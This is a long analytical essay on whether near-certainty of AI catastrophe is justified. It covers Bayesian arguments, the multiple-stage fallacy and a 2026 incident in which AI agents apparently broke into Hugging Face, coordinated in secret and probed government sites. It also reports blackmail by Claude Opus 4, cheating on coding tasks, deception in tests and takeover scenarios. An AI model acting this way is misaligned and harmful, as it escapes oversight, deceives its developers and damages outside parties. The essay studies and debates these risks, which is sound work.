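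People still disagree about what the incidents were a warning of. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". Hundreds of agents had worked together in secret, and he was most disturbed by how they communicated and how selflessly some of them acted for the group. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, objected to words like "rogue". She thought people were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task the AI had been told to do and given the tools for.

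The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the episode as the rise and fall of secret "AI civilizations", and his account spread widely. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called it "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed with him. But Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed much better tests and containment.

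Richard Hanania, a more optimistic writer, compared the tests to crashing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), he added that the dangers of new technologies usually become apparent quickly. The comparison is partly fair because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals. But unlike a properly run crash test, the tests affected an outside party, Hugging Face.

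Khlaaf may well be right about the cause, but her explanation is compatible with the pessimists' argument. MIRI's core argument requires only an AI that keeps steering toward an outcome despite obstacles, which is roughly what these agents did. The two readings differ mainly in the response they support. Better containment is the right response if the problem was poor security, but it only postpones the problem if the incident was an early example of something that containment will eventually fail to stop.

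Three months after the break-in, still only some observers saw it as a warning. On 23 October, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that critics of the industry were blaming many of the incidents on companies' own security lapses, while others feared that AIs might break away and pursue their own agenda. Two days later, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had simply not restricted its agents properly, and that journalists had panicked because they trusted the industry's stories about how powerful its products are.

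### What companies and governments did

The first large response was an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed in late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and, after a short delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not signed when Alexander wrote, but his company appeared to endorse the letter.

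In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after disclosing that its agents had also probed US government websites, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident of having better safeguards, according to the Associated Press. It also shelved a planned release because of results from internal tests.

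In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its competitors.

These are real sacrifices for companies in a race, and they count against the prediction that everyone would ignore a warning shot. But one company can't slow overall progress much by stopping. Alexander estimates that removing any single company from the race would slow progress by less than 10 percent, and he thinks it might even speed progress up if the company's researchers and computing power moved to the leading project. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication *Transformer*, interpreted the letter as an attempt to solve this problem. Each company believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing,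 and many Americans believe the same about the United States stopping without China. If everyone is willing to stop provided that the others do, saying so publicly helps.

Coordination on that scale probably needs governments, and the American government has mostly declined. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he promised not to hold the technology back and had said a few days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

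Congress has shown more interest. In late July Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down. In a first reading of the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a regular survey of AI news, called it "at least a real attempt", but noted that it does not require companies to keep the risk of catastrophe below a set level and would permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules.

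Even a president who wanted a pause might not get one. In his 2026 opinions post, written before the Hugging Face incident, Alexander gave only a 15 percent chance that negotiations with China would succeed if the United States decided to seek a pause immediately. China is behind in the race and would gain from any delay, but it has a reputation for being difficult to negotiate with, and he expected the Trump administration to handle the talks badly. That estimate excluded worlds in which warning shots had already changed the politics. He gave a 40 percent chance of a good pause at some point, so he presumably expects the politics to improve.

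Some reactions also went in the direction that Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for defenders everywhere. That may be sensible advice against hackers, but it means spreading capable AI more widely, while pessimists want people to stop building more capable AI. Alexander called the letter great news because it made slowing down a respectable proposal that researchers could support without fear of their employers. By Alexander's account, Soares responded that it was too little, too late.

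### How frightened people became

The incidents do not meet Alexander's definition because the fear they caused never came close to the levels of September 2001 or March 2020. The absence of deaths does not rule them out, since the definition allows for near-disasters. In early September Senator Bernie Sanders warned of "potentially cataclysmic results", and the blogger Manton Reece objected that the hack had not hurt anyone. Reece (2026) thought stronger safety measures were the right response and that OpenAI appeared to have adopted them. His reaction was reasonable for a serious but limited accident, and calmer than people's reaction to 9/11.

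Polls similarly show that most people were worried about AI when asked but didn't treat it as an emergency. Mowshowitz collected several in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. In one, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. In another, 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But when the pollster David Shor compared how important voters considered 39 issues, AI came 22nd, about level with crime.

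But Shor found that AI had gained as much importance with voters in one week as in the whole previous year. The jump came after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, resigned in September. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Ilya Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024 amid disputes over safety, but both departures drew less attention than Coxon's (Fortune, 2026). Soares had once struggled to get lawmakers' attention, but now about six representatives came to a meeting planned with one and asked how much time was left and what they should do.

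This is evidence against the strongest version of the Lemoine effect, in which people who have dismissed a warning several times keep dismissing it. Here people reacted more strongly to a later warning than to earlier ones, perhaps because the incidents over the summer had made it believable. Their reaction also suggests that recognition can build up over many smaller shocks, whereas Alexander's definition requires a single one. But that build-up takes time, and there may not be much time if AI progress keeps accelerating.

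### How much a response could help

Someone who accepts Alexander's 50 percent and sees no other hope can remain 95 percent sure of catastrophe only if she gives at most a 10 percent chance that people would then respond and save themselves (0.05/0.50). After 2026, she could cite the President's refusal and the weakness of a voluntary accord in defense of a low figure. A moderate could answer that nothing on the scale of 9/11 has happened yet, and that a much smaller shock has already led companies to pause training and their staff to ask for a coordinated slowdown.

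A response to a warning shot would add time and effort, which help only if alignment is within reach. Alexander recalls a 2023 argument for delaying a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months would be valuable. He now thinks that moment is close, and that people have to start coordinating before it arrives because coordination is slow. In his opinions post, he estimates that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower the probability of doom by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team rushed by its company.

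The better effort may lower a pessimist's probability of catastrophe by much less than a moderate's. Suppose it lowers a moderate's from 30 to 10 percent, which multiplies the odds of survival by nearly four. On Christiano's simple model of alignment difficulty, it would also multiply a pessimist's odds of survival by nearly four. That would lower a 95 percent probability of catastrophe to about 83 percent, but a 99 percent probability only to about 96.

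These figures assume the response is certain to come. If there is a 50 percent chance of a warning shot, and a 50 percent chance that it produces a response this good, the first pessimist ends up at about 92 percent and the second at about 98. Someone who is only just near-certain would therefore have to give up near-certainty or explain why a good response is less likely than that. Someone at 99 percent can accept both 50 percent estimates and remain near-certain, provided they have good independent reasons for thinking alignment is so far out of reach.

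## Can one argument rule out all the benign models at once?

Gradual takeoff, easier alignment and useful warning shots would give people more time, better methods or more caution before anyone builds an AI that could defeat humanity. In all three cases, though, the methods must then work on that AI after being tested only on weaker ones. Pessimists think the methods will almost certainly fail at this point. If so, the same argument applies to every benign model, and another such model gives reason for hope only if it explains why the methods would work.

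### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he published in June 2022. He writes that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough that a misaligned one would kill everyone. His examples include an AI that can design self-replicating nanotechnology and pay somebody to mix the ingredients, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can learn a lot from weaker AIs beforehand, but nobody would be alive to correct a mistake made on that first try.

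Yudkowsky thinks human scientists could solve alignment in a century if they had unlimited retries, and could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The textbook would contain the simple ideas that work reliably, which a field can take decades to find. For example, most early neural networks used a complicated and fragile function in each artificial neuron, and researchers didn't switch to a far simpler one that worked better until much later.

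He also doesn't ask for perfect alignment. He would accept an AI that did some enormous engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count any survivors at all as success. This standard is lower than avoiding catastrophe, because the survivors might have no power. So if he is right that people will fail to meet it, they will also fail to avoid catastrophe.

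He expects failure partly because developers train a model by letting it make mistakes and then correcting it, which they can't do if a mistake kills them. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to very different, dangerous ones. Soares's "sharp left turn" is one account of why it might not.

Some problems may also not appear until an AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He suggests that, knowing nothing else, we should guess that this problem appears about midway through the sequence, with around half the problems of aligning a superintelligence appearing later. Researchers have now seen early forms of such deception in tests. By this rough reasoning, about half the problems should have begun to appear, which gives developers a chance to work on them, but any of the remaining problems might be fatal.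 To practise on those, developers would have to predict them, reproduce them in weaker AIs, and find solutions that still work on stronger ones.

Finally, Yudkowsky thinks building only weak, safe AIs won't solve the problem, because somebody else will build a strong one. He guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A careful developer would therefore need an AI powerful enough to stop the rest, and he thinks any AI that powerful would be dangerous. A lasting worldwide ban would remove the need for such an AI, but only by stopping everyone from building superintelligence.

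If all this is right, a gradual takeoff gives people more practice but doesn't change the problem they eventually have to solve, and good audit results show only that methods work on weak AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to warning signs in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), arguing that such signs don't help people who don't know what to do about them.

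### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence about something that has never happened by distinguishing easy calls from hard ones, in a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Likewise, a person who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but easy to predict that it could, that it will not dutifully serve the people who made it, and that it will leave no survivors.

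The distinction answers some weak objections. For instance, finding a hole in the story of Sable doesn't refute the prediction, just as showing that one molecule won't follow a particular path doesn't refute the prediction that an ice cube will melt. Someone can also be uncertain about the details and nearly certain of the outcome.

But the fate of an ice cube in hot water is easy to predict because physicists know why nearly all the paths lead to water, and because everyone has seen ice melt. An ice cube in a freezer could conceivably become a puddle in just as many ways, yet it stays frozen. Similarly, most of the goals an AI could conceivably have might be fatal to humans, but training does not pick a goal at random. Pessimists and moderates disagree about whether training is more like the hot water or the freezer.

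Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar point about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many conceivable motives for sharing them are not generous, including poisoning everyone, but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence. The comparison helps the moderates less than it seems to, because people trust their coworkers after long experience of human beings and have no such experience of superintelligences. Still, counting conceivable motives is a poor way to estimate which ones are likely in either case.

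Quirk agrees that AIs will eventually far surpass human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes an easy call that turned out wrong. Anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant in a 1972 plane disaster, would die, but she lived. They mention her as a reason for hope.

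### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even someone who finds an argument convincing has to allow for a mistake in it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. Physicists had argued that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. Ord and his colleagues pointed out that this is the chance of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound. The full probability is

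P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(unsound) × P(disaster if unsound).

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand arguments of this kind contains a serious error. The chance that the argument is wrong and disaster occurs could then be much larger than one in a billion. Such errors do happen. The designers of the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the explosion was far more powerful than they had calculated.

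Scott Alexander discussed the same problem in his 2010 essay "Confidence levels inside and outside an argument". He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A sensible reader would be much less confident, because the chance that somebody built the model badly is far greater than one in a billion.

The same reasoning applies to the shared gap. Let q be the probability that the pessimists' argument is sound, and let s be humanity's chance of survival if it isn't. Then

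overall survival chance ≥ (1 − q) × s.

The overall chance of survival can be higher because even a sound argument may leave a small chance of it. If s is 0.5, someone who is 95 percent sure of catastrophe must be at least 90 percent sure that the argument is sound, and someone who is 99 percent sure of catastrophe must be at least 98 percent sure. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. With the same s, that requires at least 99 percent confidence in the argument.

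This is the earlier limit on the weight of a benign model, with "the argument is unsound" as the model. Framing it this way helps pessimists because, if a sound argument leaves no hope, the overall survival chance can't exceed 1 − q, however many hopeful scenarios people invent. With q at 97 percent, it is at most 3 percent. But pessimists then have to defend a very high q, since each percentage point of doubt about the argument raises that limit by a point.

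Pessimists could also argue for a low s, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The mistake might be easy to repair, or people might align the first superintelligence and then lose control gradually, as in Barnett's stories. If s is only 20 percent, a q of 75 percent is enough for near-certainty. A pessimist who relies on this needs separate reasons to put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent even if the main argument fails.

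People are right to be more than 95 percent sure about ice, because their confidence doesn't depend on a single argument and experience has tested it countless times. An informal argument about a technology that doesn't exist yet has been tested much less. It can still warrant a q of 60 or 70 percent. If a sound argument leaves no hope and s is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is then 80 or 85 percent.

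### Where critics think the argument is incomplete

Kelsey Piper has debated Yudkowsky for years and agrees with about half of what he and Soares say. Her review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists three premises that they defend at length: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. She accepts the first. She thinks people would be like a five-year-old whose parents see through his plans because he doesn't know what gives the plans away. She finds the other two less certain. Current training can't guarantee how an AI will treat a suicidal user, but it does make an AI answer "four" every time someone asks for two plus two. Before reading their book, she was unsure whether people could reliably shape what an AI wants,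 and she was still unsure afterwards.

Piper also finds two premises that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on but barely defend. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to develop and pursue long-term goals. Many people who disagree with the book imagine something like a much better ChatGPT, which helps cure cancer by answering questions honestly and has no goals beyond that. If such a system is possible, people could get much of the benefit of superintelligence, and perhaps get its help with alignment, without facing the first critical try in the form Yudkowsky describes.

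Pessimists answer that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to want things, in the limited sense that a chess program wants to win. Companies are also deliberately building agents that act on their own, and Piper agrees that they aren't just building a better ChatGPT. This is a good reason to expect AIs to have goals of some kind, but an AI can pursue a task for days without having a plan for the whole future. *AGI Ruin* is mainly about AIs that could safely be given enormous power, while *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that people don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals they would be happy to see taken to the extreme. It finds the worry about alien motives less serious for AIs of intermediate ability, and those AIs could help make later ones safe.

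The other undefended premise is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Piper points out that AIs' attempts to deceive people have already taught researchers a lot, and she thinks the book is weakest when it suggests that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Yudkowsky compares waiting to letting a plane take off with a 50-50 chance of crashing, when anyone sensible would ground it before running more tests. That is a strong argument for stopping, but it works just as well if the risk is 50 percent as if it is 95, so it can't justify near-certainty.

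The philosopher Will MacAskill, who was at 3 percent in Alexander's 2023 list, has since given a range of 1 to 10 percent. He found the book's arguments worse than he had expected. His review criticised the idea that present AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that work on them is irrelevant. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that this misstates the pessimists' view, which is that such work is insufficient. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, even with help from roughly human-level AIs and extra time gained by controlling them or making deals with them.

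One reader asked instead why anybody should be confident that the work will be enough. This is a fair challenge when deciding whether to build superintelligence, because the people taking the risk ought to show that it is small. But it doesn't help estimate the probability of doom, because a person who can't tell whether the work will be enough has no reason to be 95 percent sure that it won't be.

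Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled, including how hard alignment is. They compare a superintelligence to a space probe that nobody can repair after launch, a nuclear reactor that can run out of control faster than people can react, and a computer that an intelligent attacker is trying to break into. Kraus finds these comparisons informative but inconclusive, since others are more reassuring. For example, nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

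Kraus also questions whether a misaligned AI would win. Cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes, and billions of other AIs might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those AIs on their side, so the AIs might cooperate against humans. This answer depends on alignment being hard. If people could align most of the other AIs reasonably well, one failure would not have to be fatal, and the first critical try would not be the only one.

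He also doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI powerful enough to end humanity's control. They reply that an AI people can safely test is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, just as a spacecraft on Earth is in a different situation from one near Mars. That difference exists even if AI abilities grow smoothly. But engineers do land spacecraft on Mars after testing them on Earth, and like Harms's asteroid, the comparison doesn't show how large the difference is for AI.

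*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way to make the leap smaller, similar to Alexander's hope of leaving alignment research to AIs. Developers would first make AIs about as capable as human experts trustworthy enough to follow instructions, even with more freedom than they had in training, and then hand over the remaining work. If 10,000 copies of the best researchers each worked at ten times human speed, they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. Humans would only have to get a modest first step right, and their methods would not have to work all the way from today's AIs to a superintelligence. A pessimist can answer that the handover is then the critical try, and that bad research by these AIs would be as fatal as a bad superintelligence. That may be true, but the handover is a smaller leap than the one in *AGI Ruin*, and the fact that failure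 would be fatal does not make it likely.

These objections identify several places where the shared argument could be wrong, though they don't show that it is. The pessimists' answers mostly show that failure is possible or even likely, and they would have to be much stronger to get q above 90 percent.

### How evidence changes the weights

People can also revise their weights as evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a model after an observation are

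new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the model is right / chance of it if the model is wrong).

Suppose a pessimist gives a benign model a weight of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. She then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the model is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 4 to 19, and the weight rises to about 17 percent. If humanity has an even chance of surviving on the benign model, the model's contribution to the overall survival chance rises from 2.5 to nearly 9 percentage points, and she is no longer near-certain of doom. Evidence four times as likely if the model is wrong would instead reduce its weight to about 1.3 percent.

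As with alignment audits, an observation supports the benign model only if that model predicted it more strongly than the pessimists' model did. A polite chatbot barely changes the benign model's weight if the pessimists' model predicts it almost as strongly. A thousand more polite chatbots may add almost nothing, because whatever explains the first also explains the others.

The result also depends on whether the evidence is about current models or superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a pessimist who thinks putting the chance of doom at 50 percent or less is far too optimistic concedes that Claude's apparent niceness is some reason to feel good about current language models. But the pessimist expects future AIs to be different, partly because, in their view, learning from human text is safer than reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Evidence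 about today's models would then be weak evidence about superintelligence, but it should still count a little unless the pessimist is sure that future AIs will share nothing relevant with Claude.

### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their theory from any evidence. Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about the results of training should make predictions people can already test on existing AIs, though they don't ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily developers would make capable ones behave in a friendly way, and responded to each surprise by saying it had been compatible with their theory all along.

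They make the same criticism of the gap between "before" and "after". They expect AIs to pass through a middle range, similar to Microsoft's position today, in which they are hard to shut down but can't take over the world. People can see problems in that range and correct them. They argue that OpenAI already did this between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing models, finding faults and fixing them.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection acts on a genome that contains nothing of what a person learns during life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They consider training closer to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very probably grow up to condemn it too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay replied that developers choose a fairly simple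 measure of success and a rule for updating the network, then see what works, rather than choosing each connection themselves. The reply weakens the claim that developers have fine control, but the comparison with evolution still falls far short of proof.

Another commenter in the same discussion had a good answer to the charge of unfalsifiability, and argued that some dangerous behaviour will not appear, or will be easy to counter, until AIs are very capable. A weak AI has little reason to attempt a takeover that would fail, so we should expect mostly well-behaved weak systems under both the pessimists' model and the benign model. Observing such systems therefore can't refute either model. If this makes the pessimists' model unfalsifiable for now, moderates can't claim that the same observation confirms theirs.

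But Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes do treat present systems as evidence. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they list cases of bad behaviour, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok praising Hitler. They write that these look "just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts", and not like what we'd see if AIs were easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human faults, not alien ones, and that such behaviour is rare. Whether the motives are alien matters less than Barnett and colleagues suggest, since a superintelligence with ordinary human greed could be just as dangerous.

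If these cases of bad behaviour count for the pessimists, their absence would have to count against the pessimists. Suppose bad behaviour has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the pessimists' model is right and a 40 percent chance if the benign one is. Seeing it halves the odds on the benign model. Not seeing it would have tripled them, because the chances of good behaviour are 20 and 60 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot claim both that we can learn very little from weak AIs and that the faults of weak AIs strongly support the theory.

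*AGI Ruin* contains claims that researchers can test before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky writes that new problems may appear as AIs become more intelligent, and that old ones may return after developers have suppressed them. The pessimists' model should count for less if repairs last through several large increases in ability and researchers can predict most new faults in advance, and for more if repaired faults keep returning in forms that nobody predicted. The two models predict different results, though the test would be imperfect because every AI in it would be too weak to defeat humanity.

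The pessimists' model is therefore not empty, and a lack of decisive tests doesn't make it false. But if the behaviour of weak AIs can hardly change the weights, it can't have raised the weight on the pessimists' model to 95 percent either. Nearly all of that confidence has to come from the theoretical argument. If there is an even chance of survival when the argument fails, a pessimist must be at least 90 percent sure of the argument before any decisive test is possible.

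## Does doubt about each step of the argument make catastrophe unlikely?

If the case for catastrophe needs several claims to be true, a moderate can reject near-certainty without giving weight to any rival model. She gives each claim a probability and multiplies the probabilities to get a small probability that every step of the argument holds. Unlike an average over several models, this calculation assesses a single argument.

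### Small numbers from moderate doubts

Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6 percent estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the argument's steps. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms restates those steps in a form that Bentham's Bulldog accepted.

| What has to happen | His probability |
|---|---|
| People eventually build AIs that could seize power | 90 percent |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30 percent |
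| Better alignment methods fail too | 30 percent |
| People don't catch a dangerous AI and shut the technology down in time | 40 percent |
| The AIs are able to defeat humanity | 80 percent |

Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has already happened, so the chance of all five is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

The claim that doom is near-certain is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so the first step has no bearing on it. Leaving that step out only raises the result to 2.9 percent. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even someone who gave every step a 90 percent probability would end up at 59 percent. To reach 95 percent, a pessimist would have to give each of the five steps about 99 percent.

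Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked through a longer argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has six premises about the years to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
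3. AIs that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than AIs that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the AIs in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which roughly means that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

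Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied them to get about 5 percent. A year later he raised that figure to more than 10 percent. If six premises were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 61 percent for the product to be 5 percent, so a person can think every premise is more likely than not and still get a low figure. Carlsmith's figure also accounts for the chance that the AIs he describes won't arrive by 2070, so his estimate given superintelligence would presumably be higher.

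Hanania instead multiplies the probabilities that objections to the pessimists' case are wrong. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he imagines ten objections, each with a 20 percent chance of being right. If the objections are independent and a single correct one is enough to refute the pessimists, the pessimists have a 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, chance of being right. He then lists eight objections of his own, with probabilities he admits he made up, and gets 12 percent.

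Hanania also admits that some of his objections overlap. For example, he lists both that alignment will be easy and that AIs won't seek power unless somebody programs them to, which is one way for alignment to be easy. He thinks there are more ways to split his objections than to combine them, so a longer list would make the pessimists' case look even worse. But splitting an objection adds no evidence. His 12 percent becomes about 33 percent if we count each of the two overlapping pairs he mentions once, at the higher of its two probabilities, and leave out his objection that AI research will stagnate.

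### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. At Silver's odds, he had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 percent.

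Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, it has three parts. First, people don't update enough after each stage. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the later stages should get higher probabilities, but it is hard to revise a belief far enough when the earlier successes are only imaginary. Second, people forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. Third, people choose middling probabilities because 95 percent sounds overconfident, so anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

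Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a total probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith also tried a three-premise version and again got about 5 percent. Soares pointed out that this lies between the two figures, and he worried that the estimate came mostly from the method.

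The probability that several things all happen equals the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier things have happened. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he advises people never to reason in this way. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder, 2016) describes the opposite mistake, a basic error in which people allegedly fail to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events.

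Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He says that his later numbers already assume the earlier steps have gone badly, and that his steps are less closely connected than Trump's. Harms replies that saying so is not enough. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his estimate by taking "the outside view on each step", which means relying on a general sense that such claims are uncertain. Harms shows that the same habit can also produce a high probability of doom. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think that 99 percent is a sensible guess for that year. A hundred such guesses give

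1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63,

or a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, from a risk of only 1 percent a year. The mistake is the same as Silver's. If people had lived safely alongside superintelligence for 67 years, they would probably have found some stable arrangement, and the risk in 2093 should be well below 1 percent.

Harms has a point about the third step. If ordinary training has failed, alignment has turned out harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which should also make him less hopeful about better methods. Suppose he doubled the chance that those methods fail to 60 percent, and raised the chance that nobody shuts the technology down from 40 to 70 percent. His total would rise from 2.6 to about 9 percent. But raising the probabilities of the later steps could never take the total above 27 percent, because he gives the first two a combined probability of only 0.9 × 0.3. To get him to 95 percent,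 a pessimist would have to change his view of whether ordinary training works, which pointing out the fallacy doesn't do.

### One doubt or five?

Failing to update does the most damage when someone is torn between two worldviews. Suppose a woman gives half her weight to a grim model, on which each of five steps toward catastrophe has a 95 percent chance. She gives the other half to a hopeful model, on which each step has a 20 percent chance. Within either model the steps are independent. If she averages the two models at every step, each step gets 57.5 percent, and the chance of all five is

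0.575⁵ = 0.06.

If she works out each model to the end and averages the results, she gets

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.20⁵ = 0.5 × 0.774 + 0.5 × 0.0003 = 0.39.

Her beliefs imply an answer of 39 percent. Her one doubt is about which model is right, and the first calculation counts it five times. She could also get the right answer by multiplying, but she would have to update her weights after each step, because each step that goes badly is evidence for the grim model and so makes the next step more likely to go badly.

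| Step | Weight on the grim model before the step | Chance that the step goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 57.5 percent |
| 2 | 83 percent | 82 percent |
| 3 | 96 percent | 92 percent |
| 4 | 99 percent | 94 percent |
| 5 | 99.8 percent | 95 percent |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 39 percent. The later ones look overconfident for someone who began with even odds, so people who have learned to distrust confident forecasts find them hard to write down.

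So a person who takes the pessimists' worldview seriously can't reach a tiny probability of catastrophe by doubting its steps one at a time. But 39 percent is also far from near-certainty. Because the woman puts half her weight on the hopeful model, her estimate can't go above about 50 percent, however grim the other model is. Even if she were sure of the grim model, she would get only 77 percent, which is the chance that five steps at 95 percent each all hold.

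In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith agreed that a good argument should state any shared cause explicitly. For example, if Trump's skill as a campaigner affects his chances at every stage, a forecaster should directly estimate how likely he is to be a skilled campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested three possible shared causes: Yudkowsky being right about things in general, a fast takeoff, and a generally incompetent human response. He also offered a two-step version of the argument that is very close to averaging over models. The first step is the probability that AGI arrives by 2070, and the second is the probability that MIRI's people are right about what follows.

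But he doubted that everything has a common cause. The difficulty of alignment, for instance, has no obvious connection with how well governments respond to it. Someone who doubts both that alignment is hard and that governments will respond badly has two separate reasons for hope, and can legitimately multiply the probabilities.

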